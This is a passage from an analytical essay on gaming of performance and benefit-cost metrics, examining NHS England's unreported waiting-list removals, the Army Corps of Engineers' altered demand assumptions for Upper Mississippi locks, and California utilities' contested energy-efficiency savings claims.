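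NHS England rightly says that unreported removals are not the same as validation. If staff discover during validation that a patient has already been treated, and record this in time, she counts as an ordinary completed case. The number of unreported removals can therefore understate validation as well as overstate it. The £33 payments were for extra clock stops, so some of the removals they paid for may well be among the 18.6 million completed cases that NHS England announced as a record for 2025/26. A case can also be completed without treatment, because the patient declined it or died, or because a doctor decided against it.

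Ministers have not always distinguished validation from unreported removals. According to Andrew's annex, a minister told the Commons on 9 June 2026 that validation accounted for roughly 15 per cent of removals, which is the share that went unreported. Six days later, the health minister Karin Smyth (2026) stated in *NHS*, a written answer to Parliament, that "validation is not the same as unreported removals".

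NHS England has some evidence on who the missing patients are. For 2025 it had a valid reason for 113,000 unreported removals. Treatment had started in 49 per cent of these, compared with 50 per cent of reported completed cases. A decision not to treat accounted for 23 per cent, compared with 29 per cent of completed cases, and a missed first appointment for 11 per cent, compared with 1 per cent.

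This is somewhat reassuring, but the sample amounts to less than 4 per cent of the roughly 3.18 million unreported removals in 2025/26. Hospitals that record a reason may also keep better records generally. A second check linked removals to hospital activity and found at least one outpatient visit or admission in 73 per cent of them, compared with 87 per cent of completed cases. Both are minimum figures, because the linkage misses some activity. At most, about 27 per cent of unreported removals, or some 860,000 a year, involved no visit or admission, though a single visit does not necessarily mean that the patient was treated.

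### The target of March 2026

The NHS narrowly met its interim target. In March 2026, 65.3 per cent of the 7.11 million pathways on the list were within 18 weeks, according to NHS England's *“Huge moment” as the health service hits 18-week target* (2026). HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in ‘unreported removals’* cited experts who attributed the "majority of the improvement" that month to a "record" spike in unreported removals.

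Much of the progress came late in the year. The share rose by 2.7 percentage points in March. Patient Safety Learning, a website that reposted HSJ's analysis, reports that 21 hospital trusts got worse up to February and made their entire improvement for the year in March. Nuffield Trust's *Welcome news for Streeting as NHS target hit* (2026), a statement by a health think tank, calculated that 70 per cent of the progress since April 2025 came in the last two months. It credited a big push by staff and £120 million of short-term funding. Gaming would be likely to produce a late surge, but so would extra money that arrives late.

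NHS England has answered its critics by pointing to the long-run trend. In March, Paul's *NHS 'removing patients from waiting lists'* quoted a spokesperson who called it "completely misleading" to credit removals for the shorter lists, since unreported removals had fallen from 17 per cent of all removals in 2019 to 14 per cent in 2025. Their absolute number also fell, from an average of 281,000 a month before the pandemic to about 265,000 a month in 2025/26. The list grew before the pandemic despite these removals, so a steady flow of them can't by itself explain why it has recently shrunk.

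The critics' best argument is that the list would have grown without unreported removals. Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, pointed out that hospitals completed only 86 pathways for every 100 new referrals in May 2025. On those figures alone the list should have grown. The same holds for 2025/26 as a whole. The list fell by about 312,000 while 21.8 million pathways left it, so nearly 21.5 million must have joined. Only 18.6 million of the pathways that left were completed cases. Without the 3.18 million unreported removals, the list would have grown by almost 2.9 million.

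Some of the unreported removals were patients who had started treatment (about half, if NHS England's sample is representative), so it does not follow that 2.9 million people went untreated. Watson and Fisher list late paperwork among the likely causes and say that the public data can't show how much of the total it explains.

Monthly figures are more informative than annual shares, because a stable annual share can hide a burst of removals before a deadline. In November 2025 unreported removals rose from about 264,000 to 346,300, according to The Independent's *NHS waiting list falls to lowest level in almost three years*. The increase of about 82,000 nearly matches that month's fall in the list, which The King's Fund put at 87,000. The charity saw no significant rise in outpatient or inpatient activity over the same period, so removals explain the fall better than extra treatment does.

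A rough estimate is possible for the final sprint as well. Parallel Parliament's *NHS*, a copy of a ministerial answer, gives 2.07 million unreported removals for April to November 2025, which leaves 1.11 million of the year's total for the four months to March. January had slightly over 250,000, nearly 15 per cent more than December, so February and March together had around 630,000, about 100,000 more than two average months of that year. The list shrank by 140,000 in those two months, from 7.25 to 7.11 million. The extra removals could therefore account for most of the fall, which fits the claim by HSJ's experts.

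These removals explain less of the rise in the 18-week share. Even if all 100,000 patients had been waiting more than 18 weeks, taking them off a list of about 7.2 million would raise the share by only 0.9 percentage points, and it rose by 2.7 points in March alone. The rest of the rise probably came mostly from new referrals and from treating patients who had waited a long time. But hospitals may also have concentrated their routine removals on long waits, or reported validated cases as completed, and the published totals can't rule out either.

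### After the deadline

The list began to grow again after the deadline. By August, The King's Fund had counted a rise of almost 170,000 since March and suggested that the end of the sprint funding could be partly responsible. COVER's *NHS wait list sees third consecutive monthly increase* (2026) put the list at 7.38 million in September. The share of patients waiting no more than 18 weeks, however, was still around 65 per cent in October, when Kirby (2026), in *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target*, reported a forecast by the Health Foundation, another think tank. It projected that, if recent trends continue, the NHS will treat 92 per cent of patients within 35 weeks in 2029, rather than within the target of 18.

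A steady share on a growing list is weaker evidence of success than it looks, since new referrals count as short waits, but it does mean that March's gain lasted beyond that month. If hospitals had removed large numbers of people who still needed care, many should have returned with new referrals, lengthening the list. The list did grow, but so did referrals in general, and the statistics do not identify people who rejoined.

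That gap is one of several the statistics regulator has criticised. In March 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation's review, *NHS England’s Referral to Treatment RTT* (2026), concluded that the figures still met official standards but that users needed much clearer information on unreported removals. Andrew wrote to the regulator in June to ask whether the public could tell treatment from removal. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2026) replied that the statistics "do not yet clearly distinguish" between patients treated by hospitals and those removed without treatment. It made no finding of manipulation and welcomed NHS England's decision to publish the monthly number of unreported removals.

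In *Referral to Treatment (RTT) Waiting Times Statistics*, a page of planned developments, NHS England announced a nine-week drive to improve the data in summer and autumn 2026, along with a "deep dive" into the reasons for unreported removals. It is unclear whether the results have been published. NHS England has warned that better records may temporarily increase the number of unreported removals, because staff who review old entries find cases that ended months ago. A breakdown by reason would show how many of the missing patients had started treatment. Someone independent of the hospitals would have to trace a sample of the others and ask whether they still needed treatment.

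## The benefit-cost study for longer locks on the Upper Mississippi

An auditor could check the waits that English hospital managers reported against patients' own accounts, but the benefit-cost ratio of a public work is a forecast, and there is little to check it against until long after the decision. In the 1990s the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds river locks, dams and flood defences for the federal government, prepared such a forecast for longer locks on the Upper Mississippi and Illinois rivers.

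Towboats push barges of corn and soybeans down both rivers to New Orleans for export. A full group of barges, called a tow, is about twice as long as the older 600-foot lock chambers, so the crew has to split it and pass the halves through separately while other tows queue. The Corps considered lengthening seven locks. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2000), a federal agency that receives disclosures from whistleblowers, put the potential cost at more than $1 billion.

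### A test that the builder carries out

The Flood Control Act of 1936 requires the Corps to compare benefits with costs when it plans a water project. Congress funds only projects whose benefits are larger, according to the National Research Council's *Inland Navigation System Planning* (2001), a review of the lock study by an expert committee of the US National Academies. Projects therefore have a pass mark to meet, whereas many regulators must only "consider" costs. The test constrains the Corps, but legislators can still authorise a project that fails it, because one Congress cannot bind the next.

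The Corps does the benefit-cost study and, if the project passes, also builds the locks. The spending it counts as a cost to the country is therefore income to the Corps itself.

The discount rate decided whether the hypothetical clinic's extension passed, and it matters even more for a lock because the benefits last longer. Suppose a project costs 1,000 now and brings benefits of 50 a year for 50 years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits have a present value of 1,286 and the benefit-cost ratio is 1.29. At 7 per cent, they are worth 690 and the ratio is 0.69. The project breaks even at about 4.4 per cent. Most of the difference comes from the distant years. The 50 that arrives in the fiftieth year is worth 11.4 today at 3 per cent and only 1.7 at 7 per cent.

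A federal formula based on government bond yields sets the discount rate, so the Corps's planners can't choose it. They have far more say over the estimate of annual benefits. At 7 per cent, the project would pass if the benefits were 73 a year instead of 50. For a lock, the benefits depend on how much grain farmers will ship by river decades from now.

The barge industry had its own reason to want the project to pass the benefit-cost test. Lieutenant General Robert Flowers, the head of the Corps, told a Senate subcommittee hearing in March 2001 that the users would pay half the construction cost (U.S. Senate, *Army Corps of Engineers*, 2002). If shippers and barge firms received all the benefits in the example, at 7 per cent they would pay 500 and receive 690 in benefits, even though the project would lose money for the country.

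### How barge traffic responds to price

Donald Sweeney, an economist at the Corps, led the economic part of the study from 1993. Earlier Corps studies had assumed that everyone who shipped by barge would go on doing so until barges cost as much as the next cheapest means, usually rail. But a farmer who finds the river too expensive can also sell his corn nearby, for instance to a processing plant. Sweeney's team built a spreadsheet model called ESSENCE in which some traffic leaves the river whenever barge rates rise. Its central equation, as the National Research Council gives it, is

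Q = Q₀ × [(R − y) ÷ (R − W₀)]ᴺ

Here Q is the tonnage that goes by barge, y is the barge rate in the forecast year, and W₀ is the barge rate in the base year, 1994. R is the rate for the alternative, and nobody uses a barge if y is above R. Q₀ is the tonnage that would go by barge if the rate stayed at W₀. The exponent N determines how quickly barge traffic falls as the rate rises.

Suppose barges cost $10 a ton, rail costs $14, and congestion at the locks pushes the barge rate up to $11. The fraction in brackets is then 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. The number of tons that stay on the river, out of every 100, depends on N:

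| N | Tons still going by barge |
|---|---|
| 2 | 56 |
| 1.5 | 65 |
| 1.2 | 71 |
| 1 | 75 |
| 0 | 100 |

The last row shows the Corps's older assumption. Longer locks help only the traffic that stays on the river after delays have raised the price. With a low N, more tows remain in the queue, so the forecast delays are longer and the longer locks are worth more.

The team's first argument about N was geometric. It assumed a loading point on the river surrounded by uniform farmland, with the cost of hauling grain there proportional to distance. The farmers who find barges worthwhile then live within a circle whose radius shrinks as the barge rate rises. Tonnage is proportional to the circle's area, and so to the square of its radius, which makes N equal to 2. The National Research Council called this reasoning elegant but unrealistic. If loading points are close together, their circles overlap,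 which implies a lower N. In the extreme case, the territory becomes a strip along each bank, whose area is proportional to its width, and N is 1.

### From 1.5 to 1.2

According to *Army Corps Exaggerates Demand For Longer Mississippi River Locks*, a press release from the Environmental Defense Fund, which opposed the project, Sweeney's model showed in 1998 that longer locks would not be justified for several decades, if ever. The Corps replaced him as head of the economic work that year.

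Accounts differ on why Sweeney lost the post. The Army's investigators attributed the decision to concerns about the timeliness of his work, while the Office of Special Counsel thought his unfavourable result might have been the cause. In *Response to the Testimony of James V. Mudd* (2001), Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), which represented Sweeney, quotes the investigators' summary of sworn testimony by the project's lead manager. The manager said that Sweeney lost the post only because he would not let anyone short-circuit his model to justify locks.

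In August 1998 a panel of experts estimated that N for grain was between 1 and 2. The economists, now under Richard Manguno, used the midpoint, 1.5. They also told their superiors that the long-term plan might be sensitive to this part of the model and that it needed more research.

The economists' superiors had made their wishes fairly clear. In October 1998 Colonel James Mudd, who commanded the Corps district responsible for the study, sent the economists a memo, which PEER quotes, telling them to develop the economic case for near-term construction because the nation was better served by "improvements that err on the large-scale side". Mudd later said he could not remember writing it. In May 1999 he told his general that he had "killed" the idea of spending two or three more months on model building.

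In June 1999 Mudd decided that N for grain would be 1.2. He told congressmen in 2001 that the case for 1.5 had been weak because his economists had merely picked the middle of a range. He said he had asked for a value based on data. The only data available were from a 1994 survey of grain movements in Iowa. The new method divided the state into three bands and assigned an N of 1 to the eastern band, beside the Mississippi, 1.5 to the middle band and 2 to the western band. It then weighted each band by how much of its corn went to the river. The weighted average was 1.2, which the Corps applied to grain from all five states.

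Sweeney sent the team three objections that month. First, the method ignored the buyers of grain, whose willingness to pay also affects how much goes by river. Second, it ignored that most river grain leaves from a few loading points with rail access, which draw on distant farms and should therefore have a high N. Third, putting an average N into a non-linear formula doesn't give the average of the separate demand curves.

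He was right about the mathematics, but this error slightly weakened the case for the locks. Suppose 70 per cent of the grain has an N of 1, 20 per cent has 1.5 and 10 per cent has 2, which averages 1.2. With barges at $11, 71.1 of every 100 tons would stay on the river if each group had its own curve, and 70.8 if the formula used the average. The other two objections matter much more, because both imply that 1.2 was too low.

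The most damaging evidence is that Mudd had a good idea of what value of N would justify the locks before he chose his method. According to PEER, the investigators' report paraphrases his testimony about a meeting on 5 May 1999, at which he joked that the N that would justify large-scale construction was 1.25. He explained that he had seen model results since the previous autumn in which 1.25 was in the range for such construction. A month after the meeting, he adopted a method that gave a value just below 1.25, though his choice could still have been sincere.

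### What the Army's investigators found

Sweeney took his allegations to the Office of Special Counsel in February 2000, and it asked the Secretary of Defense to investigate. The Army's Inspector General reported in November. As CBS News' *Army Corps Engineered Numbers* summarised the report, officers had ordered changes in order to reverse the preliminary finding that costs would far outweigh benefits. It cleared six officials, alleged no crimes and found against three officers:

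- Major General Russell Fuhrman, the second in command of the Corps, had voiced disappointment with the preliminary result and a preference for large-scale construction. He had also said that the Corps should be an advocate for improving the waterways. The report called this the first step towards a climate in which staff abandoned objectivity.
- Major General Phillip Anderson, who commanded the Mississippi Valley division, had contributed to that climate and given the barge industry improper access to the study. Companies even received the task of calculating some of the economic benefits.
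- Mudd had personally directed the change to N so that the project would show positive net benefits. Reggie McLeod, the editor of the river magazine Big River, adds that in the investigators' view he knew the value was mathematically flawed and that his economists advised against it.

The report also found "strong indications" that the preference for large projects might extend throughout the Corps, according to Government Executive's *Army IG says Corps of Engineers rigged data on huge project*. PEER's *Pentagon Report Vindicates Corps Whistleblower* lists three causes that the investigators identified: an internal initiative to "Grow the Corps", the agency's dependence on projects for its money, and its treatment of the barge industry as a customer. These causes could also bias studies of other rivers, which makes them more worrying than one colonel's choice of exponent.

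Newspapers described the data as rigged and falsified. Falsification is hard to prove because nobody knew the true value of N. According to McLeod, Manguno told Senate investigators that Mudd had directed him to change the data to justify expansion. But Manguno said in a sworn statement that he could not conclude that 1.2 was outside the range of uncertainty. The Inspector General wrote that the officers "knew, or reasonably should have known" that their actions would contribute to a substandard study, which covers carelessness as well as deceit. The Army's Vice Chief of Staff admonished Mudd but did not formally reprimand him, because he believed that Mudd had considered his own method more reasonable. On this evidence, the change looks like gaming through a disputed assumption, with strong signs of motive but no proof that Mudd thought the figure was false.

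### The defence, and the faults in Sweeney's model

Flowers told the senators that his officers had intervened because the model was not working. He argued that Sweeney had made his allegations when the study was far from complete and still faced several serious reviews. Mudd called the investigators' report "slanderous drivel" and said that Sweeney's model had been built to produce a recommendation to do nothing.

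The officers had some support for their view of the model. The National Research Council praised its theoretical aims but concluded that its flaws were too serious for the Corps to use its results. New Orleans was the only market in the model, so the model could not send grain elsewhere when the river was congested. Its tonnages came from 1991 and its freight rates from a single day in September 1994. The forecasts for 1995 to 2000 had grain exports rising, but they fell. Sweeney himself said in December 2000 that he would not trust benefits calculated with any of the proposed values of N, and that he would use a different formula if he started over.

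PEER replied that outside contractors had produced the traffic forecasts and freight rates, and that Mudd had repeatedly refused his economists' requests for better data. That partly answers the charge of incompetence, though Sweeney's team did design the model.

Many of the faults the reviewers identified made the locks look better. Leaving out other markets probably overstated the cost of congestion. The estimated rail rates were too high because they omitted new contracts and equipment, and using one day's rates excluded the periods when rail was cheaper than barge. Both tended to inflate the benefits. A model with these faults was hardly rigged to recommend doing nothing. Correcting them would have weakened the case for construction, whereas Mudd's correction strengthened it.

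His best evidence was a letter from Robert Hauser, an agricultural economist at the University of Illinois, reprinted in the U.S. Senate record. Hauser used elasticity, the percentage by which tonnage falls when the barge rate rises by 1 per cent. Elasticity can be calculated from N. In the example above, an N of 1.2 gives an elasticity of 1.2 × 10 ÷ 4, or 3, at the starting rate. Hauser understood that the Corps was using about 3. His research from the 1980s had found about 2.1 on the Upper Mississippi and 1 on the Illinois, so he considered 3 an upper bound at best. On his figures, even the new N was too high and the study understated the benefits.

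PEER objected that this research was old and measured short-run responses. The objection is fair for a 50-year forecast, because over decades people can build processing plants and change what they grow. Hauser's letter is also dated 22 July 1999, after the decision, but it does show that a low N was defensible. Hauser recommended separate estimates for different stretches of river and a test of how much the results changed between elasticities of 0.5 and 3. With that test, Congress could have seen how much the results depended on a number that nobody had measured.

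The reviewers similarly suggested that, for the whole study, the Corps could report the chance that benefits would exceed costs, for example 55 per cent, instead of a single ratio. Errors in past forecasts gave good reason to do so. In 1975 and again in 1982, the Corps predicted that about 123 million tons would pass through a rebuilt lock at Alton, Illinois, in 1999, but only 78 million did. The 1975 forecast for grain was almost exactly right, but far less oil, coal and chemicals came than expected. The Tennessee–Tombigbee canal, which opened in the 1980s, carried half a million tons of coal in its first year instead of the predicted 17 million. Both projects had won approval, so by Eliasson and Fosgerau's selection argument, some shortfall would be likely even with honest forecasters.

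The National Research Council's other main criticism was that the Corps had barely considered how scheduling, congestion fees or tradable permits to use a lock could reduce delays without longer locks. Tows waited for hours at some times while locks stood idle at others. Suppose longer locks would save 50 a year in delays, but a booking system could save 20 of that at little cost. Only the remaining 30 should then count as a benefit of the longer locks, and the ratio of 1.29 in the first example drops to 0.77. The reviewers recommended that the Corps not calculate the benefits of longer locks until it had examined these cheaper measures.

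### Whether the test stopped the project

The Corps restarted the study in 2001. Flowers put a general in charge of the study team and set up a group of senior officials from other federal agencies to guide the study. The new study gave ecosystem restoration the same prominence as navigation, as the National Research Council's *Review of the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Restructured Upper Mississippi River-Illinois* (2004) describes.

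MarineLink, a shipping news site, reported that the National Research Council had praised the study's wider scope but found that flawed demand models still left the case for longer locks unproven. According to the Environmental Defense Fund, the Corps then replaced Sweeney's model with older methods that ignored alternative grain markets, which is equivalent to changing N from 1.2 to 0 in the equation above. If this description is accurate, the restarted study openly used an assumption more favourable to longer locks than the one that had caused the scandal. PEER's *National Academies of Science Rips Corps Upper Mississippi Plan* reported a third critical review, of a plan that by then cost $2.5 billion.

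Supporters in Congress had already said the ratio should not settle the matter. At the 2001 hearing, Senator Christopher Bond of Missouri complained that the government had spent 12 years and $60 million on a 50-year projection that no economist could make reliably. He said Congress might have to decide for itself. He also argued that without new capacity a forecast of low exports would be self-fulfilling, because the river would have no room for more grain.

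In 2007 Congress authorised seven new 1,200-foot locks and ecosystem restoration in a water projects law passed over President George W. Bush's veto. Construction money took longer. In 2022 the Corps allotted $732 million from the previous year's infrastructure law to the first of the new locks, at Lock and Dam 25 in Missouri.

Failing the test therefore did not stop the project, though it probably delayed it. In early 2001 the Corps still expected to finish the original study by July 2002, and without Sweeney's disclosure a favourable ratio might have reached Congress soon afterwards. The fifteen years between authorisation and major funding are harder to interpret, because doubts about the economics and ordinary competition for construction money would both have delayed the locks.

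## Cost-effectiveness tests for energy-saving programmes in California

The savings from an energy-efficiency programme can only be estimated, even after the programme ends, because nobody can meter what customers would have used without it. California's private gas and electricity companies spent $2.1 billion of their customers' money on such programmes between 2006 and 2008. Their shareholders could gain or lose up to $450 million, depending on the estimated savings.

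The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the utilities, wants them to save energy before they buy or build more supply. It therefore has to judge whether a programme, such as rebates on efficient lamps, would cost less than supplying the energy from a power station before it approves the programme. This test also protects customers who pay for the rebates through their bills but never claim one.

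Utilities have a reason to prefer building power stations to saving energy, because regulators traditionally let them earn a return on the plant and wires they own but not on efficient lamps in customers' homes. In September 2007 the commission therefore adopted the Risk/Reward Incentive Mechanism, which gave shareholders part of the net benefit of efficiency programmes. It covered 2006 to 2008, so more than half the period had already passed.

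### How the choice of test can decide the result

Suppose it costs 1,000 to insulate a house. The utility gives the owner a rebate of 300 and spends 100 on administration. Over the life of the insulation, the utility avoids supplying energy worth 900. The owner's bills fall by 1,200, because retail prices also cover wires and other fixed costs. Analysts can judge the insulation by any of these tests:

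| Test | Whose gains and losses | Benefits | Costs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme administrator cost | The utility | 900 | 300 + 100 = 400 | 2.25 |
| Total resource cost | The utility and the owner together | 900 | 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 | 0.82 |
| Participant | The owner | 1,200 + 300 = 1,500 | 1,000 | 1.50 |
| Ratepayer impact | Customers who take no part | 900 | 400 + 1,200 = 1,600 | 0.56 |

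The rebate doesn't change the total resource cost, since it only determines who pays the first 300. The ratepayer impact test includes the revenue the utility loses, which the utility will try to recover by raising prices for everyone. The societal test, a variant of the total resource cost test, also counts benefits such as cleaner air. If those were worth 250 here, the ratio would be 1,150 ÷ 1,100, or 1.05, and the insulation would pass.

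The two main tests have different weaknesses. The utility's own test leaves out what customers spend, so a utility can improve its ratio by paying smaller rebates. If it cuts the rebate to 200 and the owner still goes ahead, the ratio rises to 900 ÷ 300, or 3.0, although the work costs as much as before. The total resource cost test includes everything the owner spends, but the usual calculation leaves out the value of a quieter and more comfortable house, which may be part of what she paid for.

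California's incentive scheme combined the two tests. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's staff report, *2006-2008 Energy Division Scenario Analysis Report* (2010), the shareholders' award was a percentage of a weighted sum: two-thirds of the net benefit under the total resource cost test plus one-third of the net benefit under the utility's own test. For the insulation, the sum is ⅔ × (−200) + ⅓ × 500, or about 33, so the project would have added to the award even though it costs the utility and its customers 200 more than it saves.

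On the staff's final figures, Southern California Gas's programmes had a net cost of $21.4 million under the total resource cost test and a net benefit of $68.0 million under the utility's own test. The weighted sum of the two results was a net benefit of $8.4 million, which entitled the company to an award of about $758,000.

### The inputs

Both main tests use the same estimate of benefits. Leaving aside the discount rate, which matters here as it did for the locks, the formula is

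benefit = number installed × energy saved per unit each year × years of life × share due to the programme × avoided cost of energy.

The net-to-gross ratio is the share of energy savings due to the programme. It excludes savings from free riders, the customers who would have bought the equipment anyway, so calculating it requires an estimate of what customers would have done without the programme.

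Because analysts multiply the inputs together, modest disagreements about each can produce a large disagreement about the benefit. For example, a utility might offer a rebate on a light fitting that uses 50 watts less than the old one. It assumes that the fitting will be on for 1,000 hours a year and last eight years, and that 80 per cent of buyers bought it because of the rebate. At an avoided cost of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the benefit is $32 per fitting. An evaluator finds 800 hours, six years and 60 per cent, which gives $14.40. Each of the evaluator's figures is lower than the utility's by a quarter or less, but if the utility spends $16 per fitting, the benefit-cost ratio falls from 2.0 to 0.9.

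Lamps caused the most trouble in California because they made up a large part of the savings. The utilities often paid manufacturers and distributors to lower the price, so they did not know who bought the lamps. A lamp in a shop is usually on for longer than one in a bedroom, and the parties disputed how many had gone to homes rather than businesses. Some buyers stored lamps instead of using them. PG&E (Pacific Gas and Electric), the largest claimant, argued that customers would install 97 per cent of them within two years of the programme's end and that it should get credit for those too.

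Efficient lamps give off less heat, so a house needs more heating in winter and less air conditioning in summer. When the staff included this effect, PG&E's gas savings fell from 96 to 76 per cent of its goal, while its electricity savings at peak demand rose from 60 to 63 per cent.

The commission set the avoided cost of energy, much as a federal formula set the discount rate for the Corps. But the utilities used a higher value for avoided greenhouse gas emissions, $30 a ton, in the calculation they submitted.

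The share of savings due to the programme was harder to establish. Evaluators asked participants whether the programme had influenced them, and the utilities objected that such answers were unreliable. The rules also deducted savings from free riders but gave no credit for customers who bought efficient equipment without a rebate because a programme had made it familiar. Where a programme had that effect, the staff's estimate of its savings was too low.

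Costs received less scrutiny than savings. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Modifying Requirements for Verification of Utility Incremental Measure Costs* withdrew the commission's requirement for an independent check of the equipment costs that utilities reported. The staff used the utilities' figures and acknowledged that the true costs might be higher or lower.

### Two estimates of the same savings

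Each utility had up to three goals, for total electricity, peak electricity demand and gas. If it averaged at least 85 per cent of its goals and reached at least 80 per cent of each, its shareholders received 9 per cent of the weighted net benefit. The share rose to 12 per cent if the average reached 100 per cent and no result was below 95 per cent. If any result was 65 per cent or lower, the utility had to return its interim awards and could owe a further penalty.

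On average, all four utilities claimed to have exceeded their goals. The commission's staff estimated that none had come close:

| Utility | Average claimed | Staff's average |
|---|---|---|
| PG&E | 138% | 70% |
| Southern California Edison | 110% | 74% |
| San Diego Gas & Electric | 101% | 66% |
| Southern California Gas | 112% | 67% |

These averages include savings from 2004 and 2005. The gap was wider for the 2006 to 2008 programmes alone. The utilities together claimed savings equal to 151 per cent of the electricity goal, and the staff found 62 per cent.

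The staff recalculated PG&E's award under several sets of assumptions, which shows where its claimed savings went:

| Assumptions | Average of goals | Lowest goal | PG&E's total award |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E's own | 138% | 119% | $180 million (the maximum) |
| PG&E's own, with the staff's count of installed equipment | 121% | 99% | $178.4 million |
| The staff's count and savings per unit, before deducting free riders | 99% | 83% | $94.4 million |
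| The same, after deducting free riders | 70% | 63% | Nothing |

The average fell by about half, but the weighted net benefit fell by seven-eighths, from $2.03 billion to $256 million. Net benefit fell further because it is calculated after subtracting costs, and the programmes cost the same however much energy they saved.

PG&E's lowest result, for peak demand, was below 65 per cent, so the company would have had to return the $74.9 million it had already received. This repayment would have left PG&E with nothing rather than with a loss, although Orvis (2016), in *Lessons for Designing Counterfactuals in Performance Incentive Mechanisms*, described the choice as one between a $180 million bonus and a $75 million penalty.

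Because of the threshold, a small difference in savings could decide whether a utility was penalised. PG&E missed the threshold by 20.5 megawatts, on a goal of 936, while San Diego Gas & Electric cleared it by less than one megawatt. The staff credited the utilities with half of the savings from their earlier lobbying for stricter building codes and appliance standards. In an alternative calculation that credited all of these savings, PG&E also escaped the penalty. Orvis points out that a smooth scale would have avoided such abrupt changes in the penalty.

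### Why the commission set its staff's estimates aside

An administrative law judge proposed that the utilities receive no further payments, according to a digest by the California Public Utilities Commission (2010). The commissioners decided in December to award further payments. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Regarding the Risk/Reward Incentive Mechanism Earnings True-Up for 2006-2008* (2010) calculated the awards mainly from the assumptions in use when the commission approved the programmes in 2005. It used the count of installed equipment from the staff's evaluation.

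The commissioners held that the scheme was unfair whether or not the staff's other estimates were accurate, and they did not find those estimates wrong. They reasoned that the utilities could not have foreseen such large changes or responded to them in time. A study showing that more lamp buyers were free riders came out only in October 2007, and PG&E had to commit its lighting subsidies at least 120 days before the lamps reached the market.

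They also objected that the goals were based on the old assumptions. If efficient lamps became so popular that everyone would buy them anyway, a utility would get no credit for any lamp but would still have to meet the same goal. This is a good argument, but it supports lowering the goals at least as well as it supports ignoring the new estimates.

The argument about timing is weaker. When the commission approved the programmes in 2005, it warned that the assumptions about free riders might be too optimistic and said it would correct them afterwards. The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, argued that the utilities should have acted on such concerns, which people had voiced for years. The commissioners replied that preliminary warnings did not give the utilities enough information to act on.

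The commission itself had said in 2007 that, without later correction, the scheme would create a "perverse incentive for utility managers to promote exaggerated savings assumptions" when they planned their programmes. In 2010 the commissioners answered that they and other parties could challenge the assumptions before the commission approved a programme. That is true in principle, but the assumptions in dispute had already passed such a review.

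Southern California Edison had lowered some of its assumptions in response to new information, while the other three companies had left theirs unchanged. Edison complained that using each company's reported assumptions would punish it for trying to "do the right thing". The commission agreed and restored Edison's older, higher values. This treated the four companies equally but cancelled the only voluntary correction, and it raised Edison's award by about $5.5 million.

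It is harder to say whether the other three gamed the metric. The commission accepted that the old assumptions may have been accurate when it adopted them, so using them was a lawful exercise of discretion. Keeping them after contrary evidence appeared looks more like gaming, since an update would have cost the shareholders money. But managers who honestly distrusted the new studies would also have kept the old assumptions.

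The California Public Utilities Commission cut the shareholders' share to 7 per cent to compensate customers for the greater risk of overpaying. The four utilities received $211.9 million in total, including $104.1 million for PG&E. PG&E's award was about 41 per cent of the net benefit estimated by the staff. Two commissioners, Dian Grueneich and Nancy Ryan, dissented.

In 2008 the utilities persuaded the commission to make interim awards harder to reclaim, because they could not book the money as income while they might have to refund it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *PUC revises provisions of its energy-efficiency program*, the commission acknowledged that this increased the risk of overpayment. In return, it withheld a larger part of each interim award and required the utilities to use updated data. The commission removed the requirement for updated data in its 2010 decision, after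 the utilities had received the interim awards.

Consumer advocates had challenged each of the three rounds of awards, and in 2015 the California Public Utilities Commission reopened them all. PG&E settled the next year by giving up its final instalment of $29.1 million, according to the commission's *Decision Adopting Settlement Agreement* (2016). It kept the other $75 million. Edison had to return $13.5 million, according to a draft resolution by the commission, and the two remaining companies settled later. Because PG&E settled, the commission never ruled on whose estimate of the company's savings was more accurate.

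### Evaluators and contractors

The staff's estimates were arguably more independent than the utilities'. In 2005 the commission had transferred responsibility for evaluations from the utilities to its staff, who had no financial stake in the awards. The staff managed an evaluation budget of $97 million, and they and their contractors answered about 1,700 comments on the results. According to Orvis, the full amount authorised for evaluation was 7.6 per cent of spending on the programmes, compared with an American average of 3 per cent.

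A 2010 study by Noah Kaufman and Karen Palmer of the research institute Resources for the Future, quoted by Orvis, found that the choice of outside evaluator appeared to be "an important determinant" of the savings found in California. This held whether they compared the results with the original projections or with the utilities' reports. The finding does not necessarily mean that any evaluator skewed its results, since evaluators can honestly differ over whom to interview and how to estimate free riders. But whoever chooses the evaluator may influence the result, even without paying for a favourable one.

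The people who install the equipment can also distort the figures. In *The Costs of Misaligned Incentives*, Blonz (2023) studied a programme in which an electric utility hired contractors to replace inefficient refrigerators. The contractors supplied the data that determined which refrigerators qualified. Blonz found that they intentionally falsified data to authorise replacements that broke the rules, because this increased their pay.

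He then found that unqualified replacements saved 30 per cent less electricity than those that followed the rules, and that each reduced the programme's benefits by $106. Without the misreporting, the programme would have produced a gain of $60 per replacement. If those averages hold generally, a programme would lose its whole net benefit once about 36 per cent of its replacements were unqualified. The estimate of lost electricity depends on the analysis. An earlier version, *The Welfare Costs of Misaligned Incentives* (Blonz, 2019), found that unqualified replacements saved only half as much as the others.

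An inspector counting the new refrigerators would have found nothing wrong, because the contractors had installed them. The false information was about the old refrigerators, which were no longer in the house. The California commission's 2010 decision relied on the same kind of count, which would have revealed missing equipment but not replacements that should never have been made.

### Later incentives

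For 2010 to 2012 the commission paid the utilities 5 per cent of what they spent on the programmes. They could earn up to 1 per cent more for complying with the commission's advance review of savings estimates, according to a PG&E filing. A company paid this way gains little by exaggerating its savings, but earns more by spending more.

A new scheme followed in 2013, with approved values for some inputs. Orvis observed that this moves disputes to the stage when the parties agree on the values, and that between 35 and 55 per cent of each utility's portfolio had no approved value. He preferred to reward a measured outcome, such as electricity use per customer, adjusted for the weather and the economy. This figure is harder to dispute, but it also changes when customers install solar panels or buy electric cars. The regulator still has to estimate what the figure would have been without the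 utility's programmes to know what the utility achieved.

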